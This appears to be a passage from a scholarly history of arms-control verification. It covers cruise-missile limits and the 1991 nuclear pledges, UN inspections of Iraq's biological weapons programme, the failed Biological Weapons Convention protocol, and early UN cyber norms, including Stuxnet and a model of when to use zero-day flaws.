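In a late-1980s article for the Naval Submarine League, an American association that supports the submarine service, Edward Lacey wrote that inspectors would first have had to establish how many cruise missiles the Soviet navy had deployed. Satellite images cannot show whether a torpedo tube holds a cruise missile, a torpedo or nothing, so to be sure of the total, inspectors would have had to board every submarine at once. Even then, there could have been more missiles ashore or on a support ship.

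Inspectors would also have had to establish each missile's range and whether it was nuclear. The negotiators wanted to limit only missiles with a range above 600 kilometres, but a navy can hide a missile's true range by never testing it that far. To tell nuclear missiles from conventional ones, inspectors would have had to examine them on board, and the navy could have changed the warheads after the inspection. A total ban would have made counting easier, because finding a single missile would have proved a violation, but Lacey thought inspectors were unlikely to find one.

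He wanted the U.S. Navy to refuse such inspections even if Moscow accepted them, because they would have given Soviet officers access to America's most sensitive submarine technology. An inspector on the way to the torpedo room might have seen some of the fittings that kept the submarine quiet.

Myers (1989), a navy lieutenant, came to a different conclusion in his master's thesis, *Political and technical verification issues of limitations on sea-launched cruise missiles*. Senior officers had argued that conventional weapons did not belong in a strategic treaty, that the missiles were too small to be counted, that nobody could tell the nuclear ones apart, and that a navy could secretly convert conventional ones into nuclear ones. Myers examined the last three arguments and found no technological barrier to verification. The methods he reviewed included guarding factory gates, tagging and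 sealing missiles, and detecting nuclear material.

Together, these methods could in principle move most of the inspection from the submarine to the factory. Inspectors at the factory gate would count each missile, check it for nuclear material and seal its canister. On later visits, they would only have to confirm that the seal was intact. This would expose much less of the submarine, but it would miss missiles built earlier or in a secret plant.

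The two men differed mainly over how much certainty was enough. Lacey wanted proof that the Soviet Union was staying within the limits, while Myers looked for "adequate verification". Myers considered adequacy a political judgement, and he advised the navy to defend the missile on its military usefulness instead of arguing that an agreement could not be verified.

An experiment in July 1989 gave him some support. The Soviet navy let American scientists place a radiation detector on a missile launcher aboard the cruiser Slava, and they identified the nuclear warhead inside. But such a detailed measurement can also reveal something about how the warhead is built.

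### The declarations attached to START I

For most of the START I talks, Soviet negotiators tried to have the treaty limit nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles. The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty*, available from the Federation of American Scientists, gives two reasons why the United States refused: the missiles were not strategic weapons, and limits on them were "inherently unverifiable".

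As a compromise, the two governments exchanged identical declarations on 31 July 1991, the day they signed the treaty. Every year, each would announce the maximum number of long-range nuclear cruise missiles it planned to have at sea in each of the next five years, and the number would never exceed 880. Each would also tell the other in confidence which classes of ship and submarine could carry them.

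According to the commentary, the declarations were politically but not legally binding. A government that broke one could expect a political response, but it would not have violated international law, and it could withdraw without legal penalty. The Senate received the texts only for information.

The ceiling of 880 was higher than the number of missiles the United States had or planned, so it required no cuts from the U.S. Navy. It also applied only to missiles aboard ships and submarines, so either government could store as many more as it liked. Both sides renounced sea-launched cruise missiles with more than one nuclear warhead, which neither had.

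In another political declaration, the Soviet Union promised to keep no more than 300 Tu-22M bombers, known in the West as Backfires, in its air force and 200 in its navy. It also promised not to give them intercontinental range, for example by equipping them for refuelling in flight. This declaration was easier to check from outside because bombers are large and have to stand on airfields.

### The exchange of pledges

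On 27 September 1991, eight weeks after the declarations, Bush went much further and announced that the United States would remove all tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. The number of cruise missiles it would have to declare therefore fell to zero. The verification problem was still unsolved, but Washington had decided that it no longer needed the missiles at sea. This supports Myers's point that verifiability was partly a political judgement.

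Nixon had asked for nothing in return when he gave up biological weapons in 1969, but Bush publicly listed the steps he wanted from Moscow. Gorbachev answered on 5 October. Corin, in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, sets out what each of them promised:

| | Bush, 27 September 1991 | Gorbachev, 5 October 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground forces | Destroy all nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range missiles | Destroy all nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for tactical missiles |
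| Ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft | Withdraw all tactical weapons, then destroy some and store the rest | The same |
| Anti-aircraft missiles | No pledge | Move the nuclear warheads to central storage |
| Long-range forces | Take bombers off alert, along with the missiles that START I would retire | Take bombers and 503 missiles off alert, and go down to 5,000 warheads instead of the 6,000 START I allowed |

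Bush kept his air-launched tactical weapons. Gorbachev also stopped nuclear testing for a year.

On 29 January 1992, a month after the Soviet Union dissolved, Yeltsin confirmed these commitments for Russia and added to them. Russia would destroy a third of its tactical warheads for ships and submarines, half of those for anti-aircraft missiles and half of those for aircraft. It would stop making long-range nuclear cruise missiles for its navy and would not develop new ones. Yeltsin also offered to destroy the existing ones.

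Corin puts the number of weapons withdrawn from service at perhaps 17,000, the deepest nuclear reduction up to then. He cites these estimates of the tactical stocks, by Joshua Handler of Princeton University:

| | 1991 | 2001 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,165 | 1,670 | 5,495 (77%) |
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 15,000–21,700 | 3,590 | 11,410–18,110 (76–83%) |

The lower Soviet figure gives a combined reduction of about 16,900 and the higher one about 23,600. The gap is almost as large as the whole American tactical arsenal of 1991. Even the American figures are not fully consistent. The United States was supposed to have 850 Lance missile warheads, but by 1997 it had dismantled 1,170.

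### Why neither side needed inspectors

A reciprocal unilateral pledge is a promise of restraint that one state makes without a treaty, expecting the other to match it. It carries little risk if that state wants to get rid of the weapons anyway, and much of the American government did. A study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff had recommended scrapping nuclear artillery, which was expensive, prone to faults and largely obsolete now that conventional weapons were more accurate. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, had wanted since the mid-1980s to eliminate the nuclear cruise missiles on ships. The National Security Archive (2016) found that Bush was taking up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier.

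In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the temptation to cheat was small at first, so the lack of monitoring hardly mattered. An army that finds its nuclear shells a nuisance gains very little by hiding some. Bush also put many of the naval weapons into storage, so he could have returned them to the fleet if Moscow had done nothing.

The pledges also came quickly. In August 1991 hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev, and for several days Washington was unsure who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal. Small warheads scattered across a disintegrating country were the easiest to steal. Bush asked his advisers for proposals in early September and announced the result about three weeks later. START I, by contrast, took nine years to negotiate and did not enter into force until December 1994, three years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

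The danger was smaller than it looked, because the Soviet military had been worried too and by early 1991 had already moved its tactical weapons out of every republic except Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. But the last three, which would soon be separate countries, still had such weapons on their soil. A Soviet document in the diary of Chernyaev, an adviser to Gorbachev, describes a committee that included all four republics and was to oversee the cuts. By the spring of 1992 the remaining weapons were in Russia.

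In November 1991 the CIA estimated that Gorbachev's pledges would eliminate almost 75 per cent of Soviet tactical warheads, but doubted that he could carry them out. It expected Moscow to ask for American help, according to an extract published by the Center for History and New Media. Congress voted up to $400 million for such help that autumn. The programme paid for warhead containers and safer rail cars, but American officials never got to watch Russia take the warheads apart.

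Sceptics reply that the cuts would have happened without any pledges. The United States had already retired several kinds of tactical weapon, and Alexei Arbatov, a Russian member of parliament, said in 1999 that the Russian weapons were due for scrapping anyway. The sceptics are probably right about many of the oldest warheads. Their argument is less convincing for the United States as a whole, because the Pentagon's policy staff had strongly opposed giving up nuclear artillery, and Bush's cuts went deeper than either Scowcroft or the Joint Chiefs had proposed. The pledges probably affected the timing of the Soviet cuts more than the final number of weapons.

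### What each side did afterwards

The American record is fairly clear. By July 1992 the United States had removed all its tactical nuclear weapons from South Korea, and all except some bombs from Europe. The number of navy units certified to handle nuclear weapons fell from 200 to 38. This drop is good evidence of a real change, because a crew that no longer trains with nuclear weapons cannot easily go back to using them. The navy still had about 320 nuclear cruise missiles in storage in 2001 and retired them in the early 2010s.

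Outsiders know much less about how far Russia carried out its pledges. In 2000 its diplomats said that it had "fully and consistently implemented" its initiatives and had removed tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. In 2004 Stephen Rademaker, an American assistant secretary of state, said there was considerable concern that Russia had not completely fulfilled its commitments. The Russian foreign ministry answered that the pledges had been gestures of goodwill and not obligations.

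The dispute is more about which weapons Russia has than how many. In the early 2020s the American government estimated the Russian tactical stock at 1,000 to 2,000 warheads, far below the level of 1991. But Gorbachev had promised to destroy every warhead for the army's tactical missiles, and in May 2024 the Russian Defence Ministry announced that army crews were practising loading nuclear warheads onto the Iskander, a short-range missile. President Putin had also said in June 2023 that the first tactical warheads had arrived in Belarus, reversing the withdrawal of 1992.

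The pledges gave Washington no good way to respond to a suspected violation. The two governments had never exchanged figures for 1991, so nobody could calculate how many warheads should remain. A missing warhead might be in a depot, dismantled or on a ship, and inspectors had no right to check. Either government could also drop a pledge without telling the other, much as an AI company can drop a safety promise. In 2002, when George W. Bush's administration suggested using parallel declarations to cut long-range warheads as well, Russia insisted on a treaty.

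### The return of nuclear cruise missiles to sea

Russia's main naval cruise missile is now the Kalibr. Russian ships and submarines have fired the conventional version at targets in Syria and Ukraine, and American officials say the missile can also carry a nuclear warhead. If they are right, Russia has broken Yeltsin's promise not to develop new nuclear cruise missiles for the navy. In June 2024 the Russian Defence Ministry said that crews would fit dummy nuclear warheads to sea-based cruise missiles and sail to patrol areas. A satellite could not show whether a ship on an ordinary patrol has real nuclear warheads aboard.

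The United States is developing SLCM-N, a replacement for the nuclear Tomahawk. The first Trump administration proposed it in 2018. The Biden administration tried to cancel it, but Congress kept funding it and passed a law requiring the navy to make it operational, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear-Armed Sea-Launched Cruise Missile (SLCM-N)* (2025). In November 2026 Raytheon won a contract to develop the design further, according to Naval News' *U.S. Navy Taps Raytheon to Advance SLCM-N Nuclear Cruise Missile* (2026).

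Satam (2026) reports in *U.S. Navy Contracts Raytheon to Advance Development of Submarine-Launched Nuclear Cruise Missile* that the vessels planned to carry it include Virginia-class attack submarines. The trade publication Army Recognition reported in January 2026 that Congress had also backed putting it on a future class of battleship. The 1991 pledge had removed nuclear weapons from attack submarines and surface ships.

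The schedule could slip. ExchangeMonitor's *Fischer criticizes lack of SLCM-N funding, discourages reconciliation process* (2026) reported that the administration left the missile out of its 2027 budget request, although Congress wants it in service by 2032. In written testimony to the House in April 2026, the Pentagon official Kadlec (2026) promised a limited first capability in the early 2030s. If the navy meets that date, Bush's pledge will have kept nuclear cruise missiles off American ships and submarines for about forty years.

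## Attempts to add verification to the biological weapons ban, 1991 to 2026

From 1991 to 1998, UN inspectors searching Iraq for biological weapons had powers that no government has ever accepted voluntarily. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), had the right to visit any site without notice, question staff and examine records. Iraq had lost the Gulf War, and the Security Council would lift economic sanctions only if Iraq gave up its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. During the same years, diplomats in Geneva tried to add a much milder system of inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention.

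### Iraq's growth media

Iraq cleaned up its biological weapons sites between June and August 1991, before the first biological inspectors arrived, according to a document by UN inspectors (United Nations, 2003). The inspectors found no weapons, and for four years Iraq told them it had never made any. It admitted only to a small research programme in which ten people had written ten papers on three kinds of bacteria.

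UNSCOM made more progress by tracing what Iraq had bought. To grow bacteria in quantity, a laboratory needs a nutrient mixture called growth medium. By April 1995, the inspectors had learned that Iraq imported nearly 39,000 kilograms of growth media in 1988, supposedly for hospital laboratories (United Nations, 1995). By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the shipment would have lasted them almost two centuries, although the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five years.

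The packaging was also wrong for hospitals, which normally receive growth media in packs of up to one kilogram because an opened pack spoils quickly. Iraq's had come in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The types of media suited producing anthrax and botulinum toxin, and did not include those that hospitals use most. Iraq called the order a one-off mistake, but UNSCOM had evidence that Iraq bought more large packages in 1989 and 1990.

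The inspectors found 22 of the 39 tonnes still in storage. Iraq claimed that it had sent the other 17 tonnes to regional hospitals, and that rioters had destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork, after the war. None had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. Iraq produced delivery documents but later admitted that it had "recreated" them.

Other purchases also looked suspicious. Iraq had bought a spray dryer that could make particles of 1 to 10 micrometres, a good size for spreading a biological agent through the air. The Al Hakam plant, which Iraq said made animal feed, had expensive air filters that a feed plant does not need. UNSCOM had no direct proof, but almost every item was hard to explain innocently, and it concluded that there was a high risk that Iraq had produced biological agents.

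### What the 1995 defection added

Coe and Vaynman write that most of the biological programme came to light only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected. The dates in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) only partly support this. On 1 July 1995, before Kamel left Baghdad on 7 August, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme and produced biological agents, though it denied having put them into weapons.

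Ten days after Kamel left, Iraq withdrew its latest declaration and gave a much fuller account. Iraq had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with botulinum toxin, anthrax or aflatoxin, a mould poison that can cause liver cancer, and had deployed them at four locations in January 1991. On 20 August an Iraqi general directed the inspectors to a farm he said had belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house they found more than half a million pages of documents, most of them about the nuclear programme.

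The inspectors got Iraq to admit production without a defector's help, although Iraq also hoped the admission would end sanctions. They learned about the filled weapons only after the defection. The difference makes sense because foreign suppliers keep records of their sales, while a state that fills its own bombs can keep the evidence at home.

Accounting for materials is also weak because a government that knows which gap the inspectors want to close can make up a number that closes it. UNSCOM suspected that Iraq had adjusted its new production figures to explain the missing 17 tonnes. As late as 1999, UNSCOM could not draw up a reliable balance of biological materials (United Nations, 1999).

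By then UNSCOM had put a great deal of effort into a single country, Iraq. Its biological monitoring covered about 80 sites, including breweries, vaccine plants and universities. Between April and October 1995 its staff made more than 150 visits, over 20 of them to Al Hakam. They had already installed 16 cameras there while Iraq still claimed it was an animal feed plant. Iraq later admitted that the plant had produced 8,425 litres of anthrax in 1990, and UNSCOM had it demolished in 1996.

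Monitoring was probably better at preventing new production than at establishing what Iraq had done in the past. UNSCOM's successor reported that checks on imports and exports had given "a high degree of confidence" that Iraq was not diverting dual-use goods to weapons (United Nations, 2006).

### Inspections and espionage

Iraq continued to obstruct some inspections after 1995. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to the transparency–security trade-off. Almost all the obstructed visits involved Saddam's palaces or the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and protected Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and anything inspectors learned about his guards could have helped it do so. Saddam and his officials discuss this danger in captured recordings.

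They had good reason to worry. In March 1999 The Washington Post reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in equipment they installed for UNSCOM in 1996. The equipment relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, while the antennas intercepted messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer points out in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that the interception had nothing to do with UNSCOM's task, and UNSCOM reportedly did not know about it. In CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but said it was all meant to support UNSCOM.

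The Arms Control Association described press reports that information from UNSCOM had helped the United States choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this would increase M, the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict.

Fear of espionage explains less of Iraq's behaviour before 1995, when it had a weapons programme to hide. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that Iraq's leaders were trapped, because new revelations made the lifting of sanctions unlikely and continued denial prevented it. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter drawing on captured Iraqi records, describes how Iraq tried to admit only what it thought its opponents already knew. Its leaders conceded less as they came to believe that the sanctions would never end. In August 1991 Saddam complained to his advisers that he had given up his weapons without receiving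 even "a piece of bread" in return. The chapter finds that American demands for access to his security apparatus mattered more in the later 1990s, especially after 1998.

Coe and Vaynman claim that without the trade-off Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections, and the 2003 war would not have happened. This is probably too strong, because even inspectors who could not have leaked anything would have asked Iraq to confess to past violations, and Iraq expected punishment for confessing. According to War on the Rocks' *The Icarus Trap*, the revelations of 1995 only made the inspectors and American leaders more certain that Iraq was hiding something else.

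The model also leaves out the mistake that mattered most in 2003. In it, the monitoring state can miss cheating but can never see cheating where there is none. Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 and later falsified the figures, so inspectors could not distinguish destroyed weapons from hidden ones. Suppose that monitoring produces a false alarm with probability f in each period. A state that complies may then lose the benefits of the deal anyway, and the condition for deterring it from cheating becomes roughly

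δ[λ + τ(1 − λ) − f]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

With the numbers used earlier and a success rate of 0.1, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 raises the required detection probability from 0.39 to about 0.50. This calculation ignores that false alarms also make the deal less valuable to both sides. If a state is as likely to be punished when it complies as when it cheats, the left-hand side is zero and the state gains nothing by complying. Saddam seems to have come to see his position this way.

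A UN panel reviewed the inspections in early 1999, after they had stopped. It found that most of Iraq's prohibited programmes were gone but that "critical gaps" remained in what the UN knew about biological weapons. It recommended that monitoring become, if anything, more intrusive, and that UN employees carry it out where possible instead of experts on loan from governments. The panel was hardly neutral, since 14 of its 20 members came from the two inspecting organizations.

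### The annual declarations

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention had begun with something much less demanding, a 1986 agreement to exchange information every year as a confidence-building measure. They expanded the reporting forms in 1991. Each government is supposed to list its high-security laboratories, its biodefence programme, its vaccine plants and any unusual outbreaks of disease. It should also describe any offensive or defensive programme it has had since 1946.

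Only a few dozen governments filed these declarations each year in the 1990s, but by the mid-2020s more than 100 of the nearly 190 parties did. Nobody checks whether the declarations are accurate, and many governments share them only with other parties. In 1992 Russia admitted in its declaration that the Soviet offensive programme had existed, but the United States and Britain considered the account seriously incomplete.

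The declarations can still be useful, because others can compare a government's entry for a laboratory with satellite images, scientific papers and later declarations. But a missing form may mean either that a country is hiding something or that its health ministry has nobody to fill it in.

### The draft protocol

In 1991 the parties also asked a group of government experts to study whether verification was technically possible. The experts met four times in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 measures. Some, such as satellite images and surveys of scientific publications, could be used from a distance. Others, such as interviews, sampling, audits and continuous monitoring, required access to a site. The experts concluded that no single measure would be enough, but some combinations could increase confidence that countries were complying.

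Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in January 1995. By spring 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. The text would have required governments to declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain production plants. An international organization would have made short visits to randomly chosen declared sites. A government that suspected a violation could have asked for an investigation, but any investigation of a facility would have needed approval from an executive council.

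The random visits were far weaker than the inspections in Iraq:

| | UNSCOM in Iraq | Random visits under the draft protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Often none | Two weeks |
| Visitors | Resident teams, reinforced by visiting experts | Up to four people for two days |
| Access | A right under Security Council resolutions | At the host's discretion |
| Continuous monitoring | Cameras and tagged equipment at key sites | None |
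| Accounting for growth media | Yes | None |

Visits like these were mainly meant to encourage honest declarations. They would probably not have exposed Iraq's programme, since UNSCOM learned most about it from Iraq's purchases and from repeated visits.

### The American rejection

On 25 July 2001 American negotiator Donald Mahley told the other governments that the United States would not support the protocol and that further changes to the text would not make it acceptable. The American government thought the protocol would fail to catch cheats, expose American biodefence work and endanger biotechnology companies' trade secrets. It also worried that the protocol would weaken export controls on dual-use equipment.

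The objection that the protocol would miss cheats was the best founded. A cheating government could do the work at a site it had not declared, and two weeks is long enough to clean a small laboratory. Supporters of the protocol, including the European Union, replied that it did not need to catch every violation. A cheat would have had to keep its illegal work away from declared sites or risk discovery there, and other governments would have gained a way to demand answers. Some critics of the American position added that American negotiators had insisted on the weaker visits they were now complaining about.

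That September, American journalists revealed several secret biodefence projects. In one, called Bacchus, a Pentagon agency had bought commercial equipment and built a small plant in Nevada that could have made anthrax but produced only harmless substitutes. The purchases had apparently attracted no attention, which supported the argument that inspectors would miss small plants. In another project, the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet. The United States had left this work out of its annual declarations. It considered the projects defensive and therefore legal, but it would have been suspicious of similar work in Russia or Iran.

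Inspections posed a real risk to biodefence, because inspectors who see which diseases a country is preparing for also learn which ones it is not preparing for. But the projects also showed why other countries wanted more openness, since outsiders could not judge whether such work was defensive.

The evidence on trade secrets was more reassuring. During the 1990s Britain, Canada, the Netherlands, Australia, Brazil and others held trial inspections at vaccine plants, drug companies and research laboratories. The hosts covered sensitive equipment, chose which documents to show and restricted sampling. They reported that they could protect their secrets while showing visitors that the equipment fitted its stated purpose. American drug companies were not convinced, and they could cite the Russian accusations after the visits to Pfizer.

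The trials could not show how well inspectors would detect cheating, because the hosts had volunteered and generally had no illegal work to hide. American industry experts brought together by the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, thought four people could not properly assess a large plant in two days. A larger team with more time would have learned more, but would also have been more likely to discover secrets the companies wanted to protect.

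The negotiations stopped in August 2001. At the review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year. The parties have not negotiated a verification protocol since.

### Investigations, national laws and outside observers

The UN Secretary-General can investigate an alleged use of biological or chemical weapons at the request of any member state. The General Assembly gave him this role in 1987, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, and the Security Council endorsed it in 1988. No permanent member can veto an investigation. The Secretary-General draws on experts and laboratories that governments have nominated in advance.

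UN inspectors used this mechanism in Syria in 2013. They were already in Damascus when a chemical attack killed hundreds of people in its suburbs, and they confirmed the use of sarin, a nerve agent. Nobody has used the mechanism to investigate a biological attack. It covers only the use of weapons, so it could not have been used to investigate the Soviet laboratories or Al Hakam. The investigators need the cooperation of the country they visit, and a biological attack can resemble a natural outbreak, as the Sverdlovsk epidemic did.

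The Convention's own complaint procedure has been of little help. In 2022 Russia became the first country to use it, accusing the United States of supporting biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States and Ukraine denied this. That November, only Russia and China voted in the Security Council for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

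National laws address the danger from private groups. In 2004 the Security Council required every country to prohibit such groups from making or acquiring biological weapons and to control the relevant materials. The United States and many other countries also license laboratories that handle the most dangerous microbes. Such laws let a government inspect its own companies and universities without revealing anything to a rival, but they cannot stop a government running a secret programme itself.

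Researchers outside government look for biological weapons programmes in scientific papers, purchasing records and satellite images. Photographs published in 2024 showed new buildings at Sergiev Posad, one of the Russian military's closed biological sites. Some of the buildings appeared to have the features of a high-security laboratory. Russia said the site was for defensive research, and the photographs were not enough to establish whether this was true. Commercial satellites have made it harder to hide a large new laboratory, but their images don't show what work is done inside.

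### The working group of 2022 and its last session

In 2021 the United States proposed new expert talks on strengthening the Convention, though it did not endorse a return to the old protocol. In December 2022 the parties created a working group that was supposed to finish by the end of 2025 if it could. It covers seven areas:

- compliance and verification;
- scientific and technological developments;
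- confidence-building and transparency;
- national implementation;
- international cooperation;
- help for countries that suffer an attack;
- organization and finance.

The group decides by consensus, and governments tend to treat its recommendations as a package, so a dispute over one can hold up the rest. The group nearly agreed on a package in December 2024, but it failed to do so then or in 2025. Two long-standing disagreements prevented a deal. Russia and many developing countries want to negotiate a legally binding protocol, while the United States doubts that such a protocol could detect violations. Some developing countries also regard export controls as a breach of the Convention's promise to share biology for peaceful purposes.

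The dispute over exports was still unresolved in August 2026, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). The delegates made more progress on a mechanism for scientific advice, discussing how often it would report to the parties and how it would summarize its findings for review conferences. Governments have also argued over whether every country should have a seat on the scientific body or a small group of experts should do most of the work.

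Such a body could tell governments which techniques make weapons easier to build and which could help detect them, without inspecting any laboratories. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research has organized discussions on scientific advice and practical tools, according to *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lopez Conte, September 2026). *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, November 2026), by a researcher at the institute, argues that new measures should also cover threats to agriculture and equipment, as well as risks that AI makes possible.

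Current verification proposals are more modest than those of the 1990s. Several European countries have invited foreign experts to review their biodefence laboratories, starting with France in 2013. These visits are voluntary, so they reveal most about governments that have little to hide. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with an AI verification system, but he did not explain how it would work. AI could compare trade records, scientific papers and satellite images from many countries, and might detect another order like Iraq's for 39 tonnes of growth media. But it would need access to data that companies and governments often keep private, and a false alarm could be damaging.

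The working group opened its last planned session in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with one week to agree on a report. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned delegates that AI and advances in biotechnology were making biology's destructive power easier to obtain and quicker to use. "Technology is outpacing the institutional capacity to govern it," he said (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI boosting biological weapons threat*). He also noted that the Convention has no permanent scientific body, no dedicated mechanism for cooperation and no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

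The draft recommendations include the first two of these. The delegates were discussing only a path towards stronger verification measures, so even a successful session would not create an inspectorate. Any recommendations will go to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027, where the parties will again need consensus to adopt them.

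## Cyber norms and the US–China agreement on commercial theft, 1998 to 2018

UN inspectors exposed Iraq's biological weapons work partly by tracing its purchases of growth media. Inspectors could not find a cyber weapons programme that way, because it needs little more than skilled people and ordinary computers. They also could not count the weapons. A cyber weapon is code that its owner can copy in seconds at no cost, so a limit on the number of copies would be meaningless.

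A limit on the software flaws that the code exploits would make more sense, but a government could not prove it was complying without revealing the flaws.

### When to use a secret flaw

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled whether a government that can break into a particular target's computers should do so now or wait. They call this ability a resource, and it may combine several zero-day flaws with other help, such as an insider. The target may notice a break-in and close the gap, but if the government waits, somebody else may find the flaw first.

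Each year the owner knows the current stakes, meaning how much it would gain by using the resource now. It knows how often high and low stakes occur, but not when they will come. It therefore picks a threshold and uses the resource whenever the stakes reach it. The resource is then worth

V = Pr(s ≥ T) G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) w(P − S)]

where

- s is the level of the stakes this year;
- T is the threshold;
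- G(T) is the average gain in a year when the stakes reach the threshold;
- P is persistence, the probability that the resource will still work next year if the owner does not use it;
- S is stealth (not the surplus in Coe and Vaynman's model), the probability that it will still work next year if the owner does use it;
- w is the discount factor, which Coe and Vaynman call δ.

If the owner uses the resource in a given year, it gains G(T) and can expect a further wSV from later years. If the owner waits, it can expect only wPV, from later years. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities and solving for V gives the formula.

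Suppose the stakes are like the roll of a die, with every value from 1 to 6 equally likely, and let w be 0.9, P be 0.8 and S be 0.4. With a threshold of 3, the owner uses the resource in two years out of three and gains 4.5 on average. The top of the fraction is then 3, the bottom is 1 − 0.72 + 0.24 = 0.52, and the resource is worth 5.77. No other threshold does better:

| Threshold | Chance of use in a given year | Average gain when used | Value of the resource |
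|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.5 | 5.47 |
| 2 | 83% | 4.0 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 67% | 4.5 | 5.77 |
| 4 | 50% | 5.0 | 5.43 |
| 5 | 33% | 5.5 | 4.58 |
| 6 | 17% | 6.0 | 2.94 |

An attacker has more reason to wait for higher stakes when an unused resource is likely to stay usable (persistence), and more reason to use it freely when it is likely to remain usable after an attack (stealth). Waiting also makes sense when a few rare events, such as wars, matter far more than ordinary ones. Axelrod and Iliev therefore warn against judging one's own vulnerability by the attacks seen in quiet times. For arms control, this makes a lack of attacks poor evidence of restraint.

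The formula also shows how inspections could provoke some of the attacks they were supposed to prevent. Suppose that showing the flaw to inspectors would cut its persistence to 0.1 and its stealth to 0.05. The flaw would then be worth only 3.66, barely more than the average gain of 3.5 from using it once, and the best threshold would drop to 1. An owner who expected inspectors would therefore do best to use the flaw before they arrived, however low the stakes.

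### Stuxnet

The best-known cyber weapon is Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It sped up some of the centrifuges in short bursts, which damaged them without destroying them at once, and kept the control panel from showing the change. It went undetected for 17 months and temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges. Axelrod and Iliev put the delay to Iran's programme at about six months.

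Stuxnet used four zero-day flaws to infect computers from a flash drive, spread between machines that shared a printer, and take full control of them. A weapon that needs several flaws at once is less likely to keep working. If each of the four had an independent 90 per cent chance of lasting another year, the chance of all four lasting would be only 66 per cent. Axelrod and Iliev's model predicts early use when persistence is low, stealth is good and the stakes are high, and they think this is what happened with Stuxnet. But they estimated these values after the event, so the case illustrates the model more than it tests it.

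The worm eventually spread beyond Natanz, and security researchers found it in 2010. Its discovery showed the owners of power plants and factories elsewhere that somebody could sabotage their control systems. It also set a precedent for industrial sabotage, a drawback that the attackers may not have considered properly because they probably did not expect the code to escape.

### From Russia's resolution to the eleven norms

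Russia had raised the subject at the UN long before, warning in a letter circulated in September 1998 of an "information weapon" whose destructive effect might be comparable to that of weapons of mass destruction. Tikk, in *Cyber arms control and resilience*, attributes the initiative partly to Russian worries about American doctrines of information warfare. Russia edited its draft resolution before the General Assembly adopted it by consensus, according to *Cyber Security Process Brief* (2012), a history by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab. The resolution expressed concern about the misuse of information technology but banned nothing.

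Small groups of government experts then took up the subject, starting in 2004. Kastelic (2026), in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*, traces their progress. In 2010 the experts reported that countries lacked a shared understanding of which norms applied, and they recommended more dialogue. In 2013 they agreed that international law applies to states' use of computers. In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel, agreed on eleven voluntary norms. That December the General Assembly asked all members to be guided by these norms, which are still the agreed list in 2026.

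The text is in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). By type, the norms are:

| Type | What states should do |
|---|---|
| Protected targets (two norms) | Not damage critical infrastructure in violation of international law; not harm another country's computer emergency response teams, or use their own for attacks |
| Not harbouring attackers (one norm) | Not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts |
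| Helping others (three norms) | Exchange information and help prosecute criminals and terrorists; answer requests for help when another country's critical infrastructure comes under attack, including from their own territory; encourage people to report software flaws and share the remedies |
| General conduct (five norms) | Cooperate on stability; consider all relevant information after an incident; respect human rights online; protect their own infrastructure; keep supply chains trustworthy and try to stop harmful tools from spreading |

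The eleven norms cover which targets a state attacks, whom it shelters and whom it helps, but not which weapons it holds, so a government could stockpile a thousand zero-day flaws and still comply. The norm on reporting flaws comes closest to a limit on possession, but it is only a recommendation that governments encourage reporting. The experts noted that several states were developing military cyber capabilities but did not ask them to stop.

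Even the norm on critical infrastructure covers only acts that already violate international law, and the experts left each government to decide which of its infrastructure is critical. They also tied part of the norm to services for the public, so it is unclear whether the norm would have protected a uranium plant like Natanz.

There is little sign that the norms restrained anyone at first. The same month the General Assembly endorsed them, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. Russia had helped write the norms, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

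### The pressure on China

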